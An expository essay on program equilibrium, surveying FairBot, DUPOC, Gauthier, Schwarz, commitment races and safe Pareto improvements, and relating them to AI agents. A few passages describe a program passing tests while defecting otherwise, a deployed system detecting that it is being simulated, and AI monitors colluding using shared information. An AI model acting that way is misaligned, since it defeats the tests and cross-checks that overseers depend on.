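Philosophers had the same argument about people. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended "constrained maximisation", a disposition to cooperate with others who have the same disposition. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides Gauthier's reasoning into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition, because no other practical option benefits you as much. Second, once you have it, it is rational to act on it. Jordan Howard Sobel also notes that Gauthier's argument about transparent agents relies on the idea of choosing a disposition to choose.

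An orthodox theorist can accept the first step and reject the second. Barnes (1997) observes in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality* that a theory can recommend making yourself do something irrational without contradicting itself, though this may seem peculiar.

Program games test only the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why a human player should expect another to carry out an intention to cooperate when the other would benefit from ignoring it. This question doesn't arise for a submitted program, which is a fixed algorithm and can't reconsider, so the program's cooperation is poor evidence about what a player who could reconsider ought to do.

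Barnes distinguishes "behaviour games" from "disposition games". In a behaviour game, such as Newcomb's problem, the large payoff depends on a prediction of what the player will do. In a disposition game, such as Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, it depends on the player's present disposition. Kavka's puzzle has a host who pays a player for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not the player later drinks it. Barnes argues that orthodox agents do much better than Gauthier's in disposition games. An orthodox agent can cultivate the rewarded disposition by exploiting its own weakness of will, and may still take the extra payoff for defecting, which Gauthier's agent never does.

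In a program game, the code that the opponent reads is also the code that makes the move, so an orthodox submitter who wants the rewards of a cooperative disposition has to submit a program that cooperates.

The objection applies less directly to programs that compare outcomes while they run. LaVictoire's causal program does this, and its low score of 1 against its own copy does reflect how it reasons. But a submitter who follows causal decision theory and expects to meet that copy, or a FairBot, wouldn't enter the causal program. The result therefore shows only that causal decision theory can recommend building an agent that doesn't use it.

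### Is it still a Prisoner's Dilemma?

A related objection is that exchanging code changes the game, because one player's choice can now affect the other's move. Someone also has to guarantee that each program reads the code its opponent will run. The table supports the objection, since submitting DefectBot is not a dominant strategy.

Earlier work shows that enlarging a game can easily produce cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hierarchy of games devised by Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote MIRROR). Column first gets four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite of Row. Row then decides how to respond to each of the four, which gives Row 16 strategies. Both players cooperate in an equilibrium where Column imitates Row and Row cooperates only with an imitator. If Column switches to another strategy, Row defects and Column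 gets at most 1. If Row defects, Column does the same and Row gets 1. The dominance argument still holds in the original game, where these strategies don't exist.

In *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore, 2015), Binmore calls the standard analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. He had earlier argued, in *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006), that Gauthier commits the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" by assuming that people can reliably show one another how they are disposed to act. As evidence against this assumption, Binmore points to the successful deceit reported in any newspaper.

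This objection is right that FairBot does not show that cooperation is rational in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between strangers. But it doesn't settle what an agent should do if others can read or predict that agent, and such agents may exist even if people are not among them.

### Judging theories by their followers' payoffs

A tournament ranks programs by their scores, and defenders of timeless decision theory often judge theories similarly, by how well the agents who follow them do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticised this standard in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018). Functional decision theory is a successor to timeless decision theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. For each act, an agent using it asks what would happen if the theory recommended that act.

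Schwarz argues that which decision theory does better depends on how we measure success. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and that a causal decision theorist in your position would pay and do far better. If we also count how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed, the functional agent may do better.

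With ε at 0.1, an ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates with DefectBot in a tenth of their matches.

| Measure | Opponent that cooperates | Opponent that defects |
|---|---|---|
| payoff if the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| payoff if the ε-grounded FairBot defects | 0 | 1 |
| average payoff over many matches | 2 | 1.2 |

Defecting is better by the first two measures, and cooperating is better by the third, which is the one a tournament uses. Against the original FairBot, the first measure describes something that can't happen, because no program defects against a cooperating FairBot. A commenter raised a similar point with Schwarz about perfect predictors. Schwarz answered that his examples involve fallible predictors, and conceded that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population. He still preferred to compare theories across a wide range of decision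 problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, but admitted he couldn't prove this test was better.

Schwarz says an engineer would use the population measure to decide what kind of agent to build, and a submitter is in the engineer's position. Even by this measure, the result depends on the environment, since someone might punish every agent that uses functional decision theory. Barnes had considered a similar game, in which a host gives $1 to Gauthier's agents and punches orthodox ones, and concluded that it was no criticism of orthodoxy. The usual remedy is to allow only extensional problems, but Schwarz doubts that this makes the comparison neutral. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the payoff depends on a box's contents, which the agent can't affect.

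Schwarz also describes a case where the functional agent does worse because of someone else's choice. Suppose having children would make you miserable, but your father probably faced the same decision and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. Since you would rather be miserable than not exist, the theory recommends having children. A causal decision theorist in your position stays childless and is happier.

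His own proposal for building successful agents is to change what they care about. With Howard's payoffs, an agent that values the other player's points as much as its own gets a total of 4 if it cooperates with a cooperator and 3 if it defects. Against a defector, it gets 3 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. Cooperation is therefore dominant, even if the agent reasons causally. But the agent also cooperates with DefectBot, which leaves it with no points of its own. FairBot cooperates with its copy but not with DefectBot, so caring about others isn't a full substitute for responding to what they will do.

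Despite Schwarz's criticism, the tournament's scores can still guide the choice of which program to submit in a given environment. But the criticism does undermine the inference that a way of choosing is rational because programs that reason that way score highest, and that inference needs a separate argument.

### Agents that nobody submitted

One such argument is that an agent can be in this position without a submitter. If its opponent can predict it, the opponent's move depends on how the agent reasons, whether a person chose the agent's code for a tournament or the code arose some other way.

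*Translucent Players* (2016) models people who think that others may see through them. It represents this in the players' beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently. It adds no move to the game, so nobody submits a program. Suppose you and another player both intend to cooperate. If you switched to defecting, the other player would notice with probability α and then defect too. With Howard's payoffs, switching is worth α + 3(1 − α), or 3 − 2α, and cooperating is worth 2. Cooperating is therefore better if α is above one half.

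Organisations may be easier to read than people. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of governments, whose laws and declared policies, such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists, work somewhat like published source code.

A causal decision theorist can accept all this if the other player can see a change of mind in time to react, because the decision then causally affects the reaction. The theories disagree when the opponent has already finished reading. Suppose an agent that nobody designed for this game learns that a FairBot has read its code and settled on a move. Reasoning causally, the agent treats that move as fixed and defects. FairBot can't have found a proof that the agent would cooperate, so FairBot defects too and the agent gets 1. An agent whose reasoning provably led it to cooperate would have gotten 2, even though neither agent could submit a program.

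The reply therefore shows that the payoffs in program games are not just rewards for a submitter's earlier commitment. But causal decision theorists need not change their verdict. Their standard answer is that the agent would have been better off reasoning differently, but that defecting was still its best option given the opponent's move.

Critics also complain that timeless and updateless decision theory treat agents as choosing their own code. When an agent plays its exact copy, the statements "my code cooperates", "the copy's code cooperates" and "I will cooperate" are either all true or all false. If the agent can choose whether the third is true, it seems able to choose the other two, even though someone wrote the code in the past.

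The complaint is right about anyone who argues directly from "FairBot is a good program to submit" to "cooperate, as FairBot would", since that argument treats the player as the submitter. But a timeless or updateless agent doesn't have to rewrite its code. The code it already has compares the options, and it cooperates because the comparison favors cooperation. A causal program's output is just as fixed by its code, so the complaint gives no reason to prefer causal decision theory. The theories differ on whether an agent comparing its options should imagine the copy's output changing along with its own.

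### Theories that recommend replacing themselves

If a causal agent could rewrite itself before a program game, it would often install something like FairBot. Defenders of timeless decision theory see this as a defect in causal decision theory, since they think a good theory shouldn't tell its followers to stop using it. Barnes replies that a perfectly rational agent need not be the ideal agent to be, because the ideal agent might have useful weaknesses.

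A decision theory isn't always defective when it recommends replacing itself, because any theory recommends this if the reward for abandoning it is high enough. Self-replacement is a more serious objection in problems that reward only what an agent does. Causal agents aren't penalised for being causal in those problems, but they still prefer to become a different kind of agent.

A causal agent that could rewrite itself would not become a timeless agent. Suppose it can rewrite itself on Monday and will later face two Newcomb problems, each with a perfect predictor. The first predictor read the agent's code on Sunday and worked out what the agent would do, including any rewriting. The second will read the code on Tuesday.

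| | Agent that reasons causally on Monday | Timeless agent |
|---|---|---|
| predictor that read the code on Sunday | two-boxes, $1,000 | one-boxes, $1,000,000 |
| predictor that reads the code on Tuesday | one-boxes, $1,000,000 | one-boxes, $1,000,000 |
| total | $1,001,000 | $2,000,000 |

On Monday, the agent can still affect the second prediction but not the first, so it gives itself a rule to one-box in the second problem and take both boxes in the first. The new agent treats two otherwise identical problems differently depending on when someone read its code. A program tournament doesn't normally expose this behavior, because the programs read each other only after the submitters have chosen them.

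The charge gives a designer a good reason not to build an agent that reasons causally at every moment. But it refutes causal decision theory only if we also assume that it is always rational to act on the way of choosing that is best to have. That assumption is the second step of Gauthier's argument, and the orthodox theorist rejected it from the start.

### Submitters who are alike

We have assumed so far that the submitters choose their programs independently. If the submitters are copies of each other, one's choice is evidence about the other's, and causal and evidential decision theory can again lead to different choices.

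Suppose two exact copies must each enter CooperateBot, DefectBot or FairBot. An evidential submitter considers only the cases in which both enter the same program. Each copy gets 2 if both enter CooperateBot or both enter FairBot, and 1 if both enter DefectBot, so the submitter avoids DefectBot and has no reason to prefer FairBot to CooperateBot. A causal submitter treats the other entry as fixed. If she expects FairBot, she can do no better than FairBot. If she expects DefectBot, she gets 1 from either DefectBot or FairBot, so mutual defection can persist between two causal copies. If she expects CooperateBot, she enters DefectBot to get 3.

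FairBot therefore narrows the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory. If two submitters who follow causal decision theory both submit FairBot and so cooperate, neither has a reason to switch programs, even if they don't treat their own choices as evidence about the other's.

The disagreement is sharper when programs have less information about each other. In the threshold game from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, policies receive only a noisy measure of how far apart their thresholds are, and two thresholds of 1 produce full cooperation. We can change the payoffs so that each player gets 1.5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2.5 and the other player gets 0.

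If one submitter lowers the threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most one half, that submitter's policy defects with probability 2d and the other cooperates with probability 1 − d, as before. The submitter who switched now expects

2d + 1.5(1 − d) = 1.5 + 0.5d.

A causal submitter holds the other threshold fixed and therefore lowers their own to one half, expecting 1.75. The same incentive exists at every shared threshold above zero, so causal submitters end up with policies that always defect, and each gets 1. An evidential submitter who is sure that the other will make the same choice keeps the threshold at 1 and gets 1.5.

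The evidential submitter can prefer a threshold of 1 without being certain that the other submitter will make the same choice. Suppose the other makes the same choice with probability r and otherwise chooses a threshold of 1. A threshold of one half then yields 1.25 if the other matches it and 1.75 if not, for an average of 1.75 − 0.5r. Keeping the threshold at 1 is better if r is above one half. This is the old argument about near-copies, applied to the people choosing the policies.

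*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) defines a solution called "Kantian program equilibrium", in which all players run the same program and running it is a best action for everyone. One example is the Platonia Dilemma, in which a player wins a prize only if no one else claims it. If twenty players each claim it independently with probability 1/20, someone wins about 38 per cent of the time. If they all run a program that uses shared random choices to pick one winner, someone can win every time.

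The definition assumes that everyone will run the same program, and a causal submitter disputes that assumption. Binmore gives the causal answer in recalling how his mother used to ask him what would happen if everybody behaved like that. He would silently reply, "I am not everybody; I am just me." If his choice doesn't change anyone else's, he sees no reason to care what would happen if everyone made it.

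The evidential argument depends on r, and there is usually no good estimate of r for two people. Oesterheld told Filan that it is hard to judge how alike even two siblings are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that real twins cooperate more often than strangers in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there seems to be no suggestion that they do so because of evidential reasoning. Oesterheld noted that two copies of the same language model are a more realistic case. If such copies were also choosing which programs to submit, the original dispute between causal and evidential decision theory would arise again over that choice, and the programs' scores could not settle it.

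## Agent-design questions outside the tournament

A program tournament gives each entrant its opponent's complete code and guarantees that this code will choose the opponent's move. It also labels the players and their payoffs, and everyone submits at the same time. Agents outside a tournament rarely have all of this, and cooperation can fail when any part is missing.

### Programs that know only part of the code

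A company that deploys an AI system may keep its code secret, so other systems may have little information about it beyond who built it. Duclaux and colleagues extended program games to cover every level of information about the opponent's code, from complete to none. They start with a finite library of programs. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a probability distribution over the library. A "transparency map" determines which belief each possible opponent produces. If the map always puts probability 1 on the true opponent, the result is an ordinary program game. If it produces the same belief for every opponent, the programs get no information about which opponent they face, and the submitters are in effect choosing moves in the base game.

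A program also needs a rule for acting on its belief. The new version of DUPOC takes each program that it believes its opponent might be and searches for a proof that this program would cooperate if it knew it was facing DUPOC. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, called its caution.

Suppose the library contains only DefectBot and this cautious DUPOC, and the map puts probability s on the true opponent and 1 − s on the other program. DUPOC cooperates with its copy if s is at least α, and with DefectBot if 1 − s is at least α. With a caution α of 0.8, two DUPOCs cooperate only if s is at least 0.8. A caution of 0.4 lets them cooperate with less information, but if s is 0.55, DUPOC also cooperates with DefectBot. A misleading belief can make the cautious DUPOC cooperate with a defector, so it is no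 longer unexploitable.

Partial information may not help at all. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program the player plans to submit and any move, some other program makes that move and looks the same to the opponent as the planned one. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which nobody randomises have exactly the same outcomes as the base game's equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

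The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two programs form an equilibrium, but player 1 could do better in the base game by changing only its own move. Player 1 can submit a program that makes the better move and looks the same as the original. Player 2's program receives the same belief, so it makes the same move. Player 1 therefore gains, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

Testing an opponent without reading its code has the same weakness. If player 2 sees only how player 1's program behaves on some test inputs, player 1 can submit a program that passes every test and defects on all other inputs. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real interaction.

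An experiment on how much transparency cooperation needs used the eight-program library and the payoffs from the tournament. Each program had a belief about which program it was facing, and that belief favored programs similar to the true opponent. One measure of similarity counted the opponents that two programs treat differently, and the other counted the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. The transparency level was the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removed.

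With behavioral similarity and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium produced mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, this threshold was 0.14 for behavioral similarity and 0.07 for code similarity. With a caution of 1, full cooperation required full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled.

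The exact thresholds depend on the library, on the assumption that every program uses the same caution, and on the bounded consistency problem. If programs can prove within their budgets that other searches fail, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. There is also no theorem that more transparency always helps, because transparency changes what every program receives and so may change how cooperative programs behave.

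The experiment also shows that mutual defection can persist even when deviations are detectable. At any transparency level above zero, each program in the library produces a different belief, so replacing one with another is always detectable. But with a caution of 0.8, cooperation is impossible until the level reaches 0.48, because the programs don't respond strongly enough to the information they receive. Cooperation isn't desirable between all agents, since AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use the same information to collude.

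### Who guarantees the code

In a tournament, the organiser runs the same code that the opponent reads. Without an organiser, a submitter could show FairBot's code and run DefectBot. An opponent actually running FairBot would cooperate, and the submitter would get 3 instead of 2. The opponent can't detect the switch, so if both players can make it, neither has a reason to trust the code they read.

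Even an imperfect inspection can prevent this. Suppose an inspector catches the switch with probability v before anyone moves, and the honest program defects if so. Cheating then has no expected benefit if v is at least one half, the same threshold as for translucent players.

Critch and colleagues imagine how two institutions could manage without an organiser. Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings to a joint document. The document contains a prediction that both will cooperate and a statement that members of both institutions can read and understand this prediction. Each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. The document is not an enforceable contract, so the inspections have to establish that both institutions really have such a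 policy.

Inspection can also destroy cooperation. Two institutions that resemble CUPOD may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. Once they open their records, each may conclude that the other will defect, and then defect itself. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt DUPOC-like policies before revealing their inner workings.

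Enforcement can also come after the game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check only afterwards, enforced by courts or damage to reputation. With Howard's payoffs, someone who promises to cooperate and then defects against a cooperator gains 1 point. The promise holds if the penalty multiplied by the probability of getting caught is at least 1. This works without anyone reading code, as long as someone can establish what happened.

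### Choosing what to disclose

Even honest players may not want to reveal everything. Oesterheld told Filan that firms with competing trading programs have little reason to show each other their code, because one firm's gain is usually the other's loss. In other games, a player may be unable to share the information needed for an agreement without also revealing information that would harm them.

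*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.2 if weak and 0.7 if strong. A weak country 2 then accepts any share of at least 0.1, while a strong one accepts only a share of at least 0.6.

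If country 1 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 0.1. This earns it 0.9 from a weak opponent and 0.2 from war with a strong one, for an average of 0.76, whereas offering 0.6 would leave it with 0.4. When country 2 is in fact strong, they fight, and the payoffs are 0.2 for country 1 and 0.6 for country 2. Both would have done better with a peaceful split of 0.3 and 0.7.

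Country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. If country 1 didn't know where the weak point was, it would have to guess between two locations, and it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one. Once it knows the location, it would benefit from a surprise attack. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and the war goes ahead even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

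Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Country 2 submits a device that reveals its information only if country 1's device is committed to the agreed split and to not attacking the weak point. If a player submits any other device, the others punish that player without revealing their own information. Di Giovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for such games. The players can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever their private information, at least as much as they could get if the others punished them without revealing information.

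They also wrote the devices as programs, extending the ε-grounded FairBot so that players don't need identical code. But they assume that nobody can disclose false information. So conditional disclosure solves the problem of players wanting to keep secrets, but someone still has to verify what they reveal.

### Finding oneself and the opponent

LaVictoire's programs receive a description of the world in three parts: the agent's own code, the opponent's code, and the rules of the game with all the payoffs. One objection to his work is that the world isn't already divided like this. An agent would have to recognise itself and other agents in its surroundings before it could reason about how they would respond.

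The choice of boundary can change the outcome. For example, an owner might read PrudentBot's code and then install a script to play against it, choosing CooperateBot if there is a proof that PrudentBot will cooperate and DefectBot otherwise. The owner and the script together behave like FairBot, so if PrudentBot treats them as a single opponent, both sides cooperate and get 2.

If PrudentBot looks only at the installed script, it defects against either one. The owner therefore can't prove that PrudentBot will cooperate and installs DefectBot, so both sides get 1. PrudentBot's rule is the same in both cases, and it doesn't specify what counts as part of the opponent.

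Updateless decision theory partly avoids the problem, because its agent reasons about one program for the whole universe instead of about a separate opponent. But someone still has to write that program and mark the places where it runs the agent. In Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem, for example, the code calls the agent by name. A real predictor might use differently written code that gives the same answers. The agent would then have to prove that the predictor's output always matches its own, and no algorithm can determine in general whether two programs behave alike.

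An agent also has to work out the payoffs. To predict whether a punishment would deter someone, it needs to know what that person values, and people have reasons to misrepresent this. A tournament avoids this problem by publishing the payoff table.

### Two deals and no agreement

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious agreement, but many other games have several good agreements, and the players disagree about which is best. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems because they allow many bad outcomes as well as good ones, and because having more equilibria makes it harder for players to settle on the same one.

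In the following game, two players can agree on deal A, agree on deal B, or make no deal. Each player gets 4 from their own favorite deal and 2 from the other player's favorite.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays "no deal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays "no deal"** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

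Suppose both players submit LaVictoire's timeless program from April 2012, with "no deal" as the equilibrium it falls back on.

1. Player 1's program works out that player 2's program would play A against an opponent that always plays A, since any other move would earn it nothing. Player 1's program therefore chooses deal A, worth 4.
2. By the same reasoning, player 2's program chooses deal B.
3. Each program then checks whether its opponent's actual move will give it 4. Player 2's program will play either B or "no deal", never A, so player 1's check fails. Player 2's check fails too.
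4. Both programs play "no deal" and get 1, though either deal would have given each of them at least 2.

Each program would have accepted the other's favorite deal from an opponent that always insisted on it. Insisting can therefore pay. The table shows what a submitter earns with the timeless program and with a stubborn program that always plays the submitter's favorite deal:

| Submitted program | Against a timeless program | Against a stubborn program |
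|---|---|---|
| **Timeless** | 1 | 2 |
| **Stubborn** | 4 | 0 |

If the other submitter enters the timeless program with probability q and the stubborn one otherwise, the stubborn program has an expected payoff of 4q and the timeless program has one of 2 − q. Entering the stubborn program is therefore better whenever q is above 0.4. If both submitters believe q is above 0.4, both enter stubborn programs and get 0.

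A program that insists on deal A against a timeless opponent but gives way to a stubborn one gets 0 against the timeless program. The timeless program works out how its opponent would treat a program that always plays B. Because the opponent would give way, the timeless program insists on deal B, fails its check and plays "no deal". A program can therefore win concessions from a timeless program only if it wouldn't make them to a stubborn one.

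### Safe Pareto improvements

Submitters can also make failures of bargaining less harmful. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed "safe Pareto improvements", which change how the players' representatives act so that no player can end up worse off and sometimes at least one does better. For example, two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the damage of fighting without having to agree on who would have won.

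*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* does this with programs that can renegotiate:

```
Renegotiation program
input: the opponent's source code X
if X is also a renegotiation program:
    work out the moves of the two default programs
    find the improvement that each side proposes on this outcome
    if both sides propose the same improvement:
        play my part of it
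    else:
        play my default program's move
else:
    run my default program on X
```

In the two-deal game, if the default programs play A and B, each player gets 0. If both renegotiation programs then propose a shared coin toss between the two deals, each player's expected payoff is 3. If they propose different things, the players still get 0. So a submitter loses nothing by adding renegotiation to a default program, provided opponents don't treat the program worse because it can renegotiate.

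The players still have to choose an improvement. Player 1 might propose a coin that selects deal A four times out of five, worth 3.6 to player 1 and 2.4 to player 2, while player 2 proposes the reverse. The original disagreement then becomes one about which coin to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the "SPI selection problem".

The paper gives a partial solution, in which each program accepts a set of outcomes instead of just one. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the two-deal game, the efficient outcomes are the two deals and the lotteries between them, so the least either player gets in any of them is 2. If the players would otherwise get 0 each, player 1's program also accepts every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 2 and player 1 at least 2. Player 2's program does the same with the roles reversed.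 The only outcome that both programs add is the one where each player gets 2. The programs can give each player 2 on average with a shared random choice that selects A, B or a mismatch with probability one third each.

This concession never gives player 2 more than deal A does, so player 1 can make it without weakening a demand for deal A, and player 2 gains nothing by bargaining harder in response. The program also makes the concession depend on its opponent's code, so accepting 2 doesn't replace a better outcome that the opponent would have allowed.

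The paper proves that for any program that leaves either player with less than this minimum, the submitter always has a program of this kind that they like at least as much. The result assumes that each submitter is certain the other's program won't punish these concessions. It guarantees only the minimum, so the players may remain at 2 each even though a fair coin toss would give them 3. Each program must also read the other's code accurately and recognise it as a renegotiation program, so the guarantee fails if players can hide or fake their code.

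*Promises Made, Promises Kept* avoids reading code by using commitments that others can check afterwards. In one example, about a dispute over a seaway, the players replace part of the game with a "token" version. An outcome worth v to a player in the original is worth 0.6v + 2 in the token version. This is an improvement whenever v is below 5, and it leaves each player's ranking of the outcomes unchanged. An outsider only has to check that the players kept to the token moves. The improvement is safe only if they make the same choices as they would have made in the original game, which is plausible but not certain. If they do, both do better whichever outcome they reach.

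### Racing to commit

Nobody can commit first in a tournament, because everyone submits at the same time. Outside a tournament, a player who visibly commits to deal A before the other has chosen gets 4, since the other player's best reply is A. Each player therefore wants to commit first. If they hurry, both may commit before either notices the other's commitment, and both get 0.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, can get caught in commitment races, with disastrous results if they commit too soon. Such agents ignore, for example, whether someone created the present situation by behaving badly. When one faces an opponent who has already made an unreasonable commitment, it gives way if that now leads to the better result, which rewards the opponent for committing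 early. Kokotajlo described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held.

A commitment race also makes it risky to learn about an opponent. An agent that reads its opponent's code may discover that the opponent is already committed to deal B, and its best reply is then to accept B. An agent that commits before reading can't change its choice in response to what it finds. Each player may therefore do better by not reading the other's code until it has committed, whereas in most of the program games described so far, more information made cooperation easier.

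Updateless decision theory doesn't solve the problem. An updateless agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it started with. If it initially assigned more than 40 per cent probability to its opponent using the timeless program, and the rest to a stubborn one, it prefers to play A whatever it later learns. It still plays A after reading that the opponent will always play B, and gets 0, whereas an agent that updated would play B and get 2. Two updateless agents that start out equally optimistic about each other can therefore commit themselves to the worst outcome.

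One proposed remedy is to delay when commitments become binding. During the delay, each player can see the others' commitments and then confirm or withdraw its own. This lets the players notice a clash, but it can start another race to confirm first.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure from an opponent's commitments by making its own commitments before simulating the opponent. In April 2025, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from becoming a disaster, which would not solve the commitment race itself.

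### Beliefs that fall short of proof

Barasz and colleagues represent agents as formulas of arithmetic that act on proofs. Filan suggested to Oesterheld that the proofs stand in for good beliefs about the other agent, in the hope that something like Löb's theorem also holds for uncertain beliefs. Oesterheld agreed, but said that the mathematics still differs somewhat from how real agents would work.

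The probabilistic version of DUPOC can cooperate with an opponent that moves at random, but it still needs a proof that the opponent is likely enough to cooperate. A real agent may have to rely instead on an estimate that could be wrong.

An imperfect forecast can still give an opponent a reason to cooperate. Suppose an agent forecasts its opponent's move correctly with probability r and plays the move it forecasts. With Howard's payoffs, the opponent does better by cooperating if r is above three quarters. The same threshold applies to an evidential decision theorist facing a near-copy, who cooperates if the probability that their moves match is above three quarters.

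When two such forecasters meet, each has to forecast the other's forecast. If both expect cooperation, both cooperate, and if both expect defection, both defect. The forecasts are accurate in either case, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which will happen. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate, but a forecaster has no comparable rule unless its designer supplies one.

Filan and Oesterheld also mentioned reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. With such an oracle, two programs that copy each other's moves would no longer run forever. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be self-consistent, and Filan noted that whether the programs cooperate would depend on which oracle they used.

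### Agents that nobody wrote by hand

FairBot's rule fits in a few lines, and anyone who reads them knows what would make it cooperate. A trained neural network's behavior depends on a very large number of numerical weights, so someone can have its complete code and still not understand it.

DUPOC rewards only cooperation that it can verify. Critch and colleagues point out that an opponent made of "spaghetti code", which DUPOC can't analyze efficiently, gets no reward for cooperating. With Howard's payoffs, an unreadable program that always cooperates gets 0 against DUPOC, while DefectBot gets 1. A population with many DUPOCs would therefore favor readable programs. Critch and colleagues left open when such a population would evolve to consist entirely of programs that reward readable cooperation.

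Agents can also respond to simpler facts about each other, such as a similarity score. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that language models offer another kind of partial information. One player may know the prompt another has given to a model but not the model's weights, or may have the weights but be unable to learn much from them. In the experiments with language models as programmers, the models wrote ordinary programs for each other to read, so the players never had to understand a model's weights.

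The ε-grounded FairBot only has to run such a network, not prove anything about it. The usual weakness of black-box tests is that an opponent can detect the test and behave well only then. FairBot avoids this by running its opponent on the same input that the opponent receives in the real match. But this requires a complete working copy of the opponent, which its owner may not want to hand over. A deployed system may also receive messages or other information that a simulation doesn't reproduce, and it could use them to tell whether it is being simulated.

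Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their programs and neural networks such as language models. They expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, to help identify features that other agents could use to predict a model's behavior. An agent that relied on such a feature would also need to know that the model couldn't change its move while keeping the feature, since that would be another undetectable deviation.
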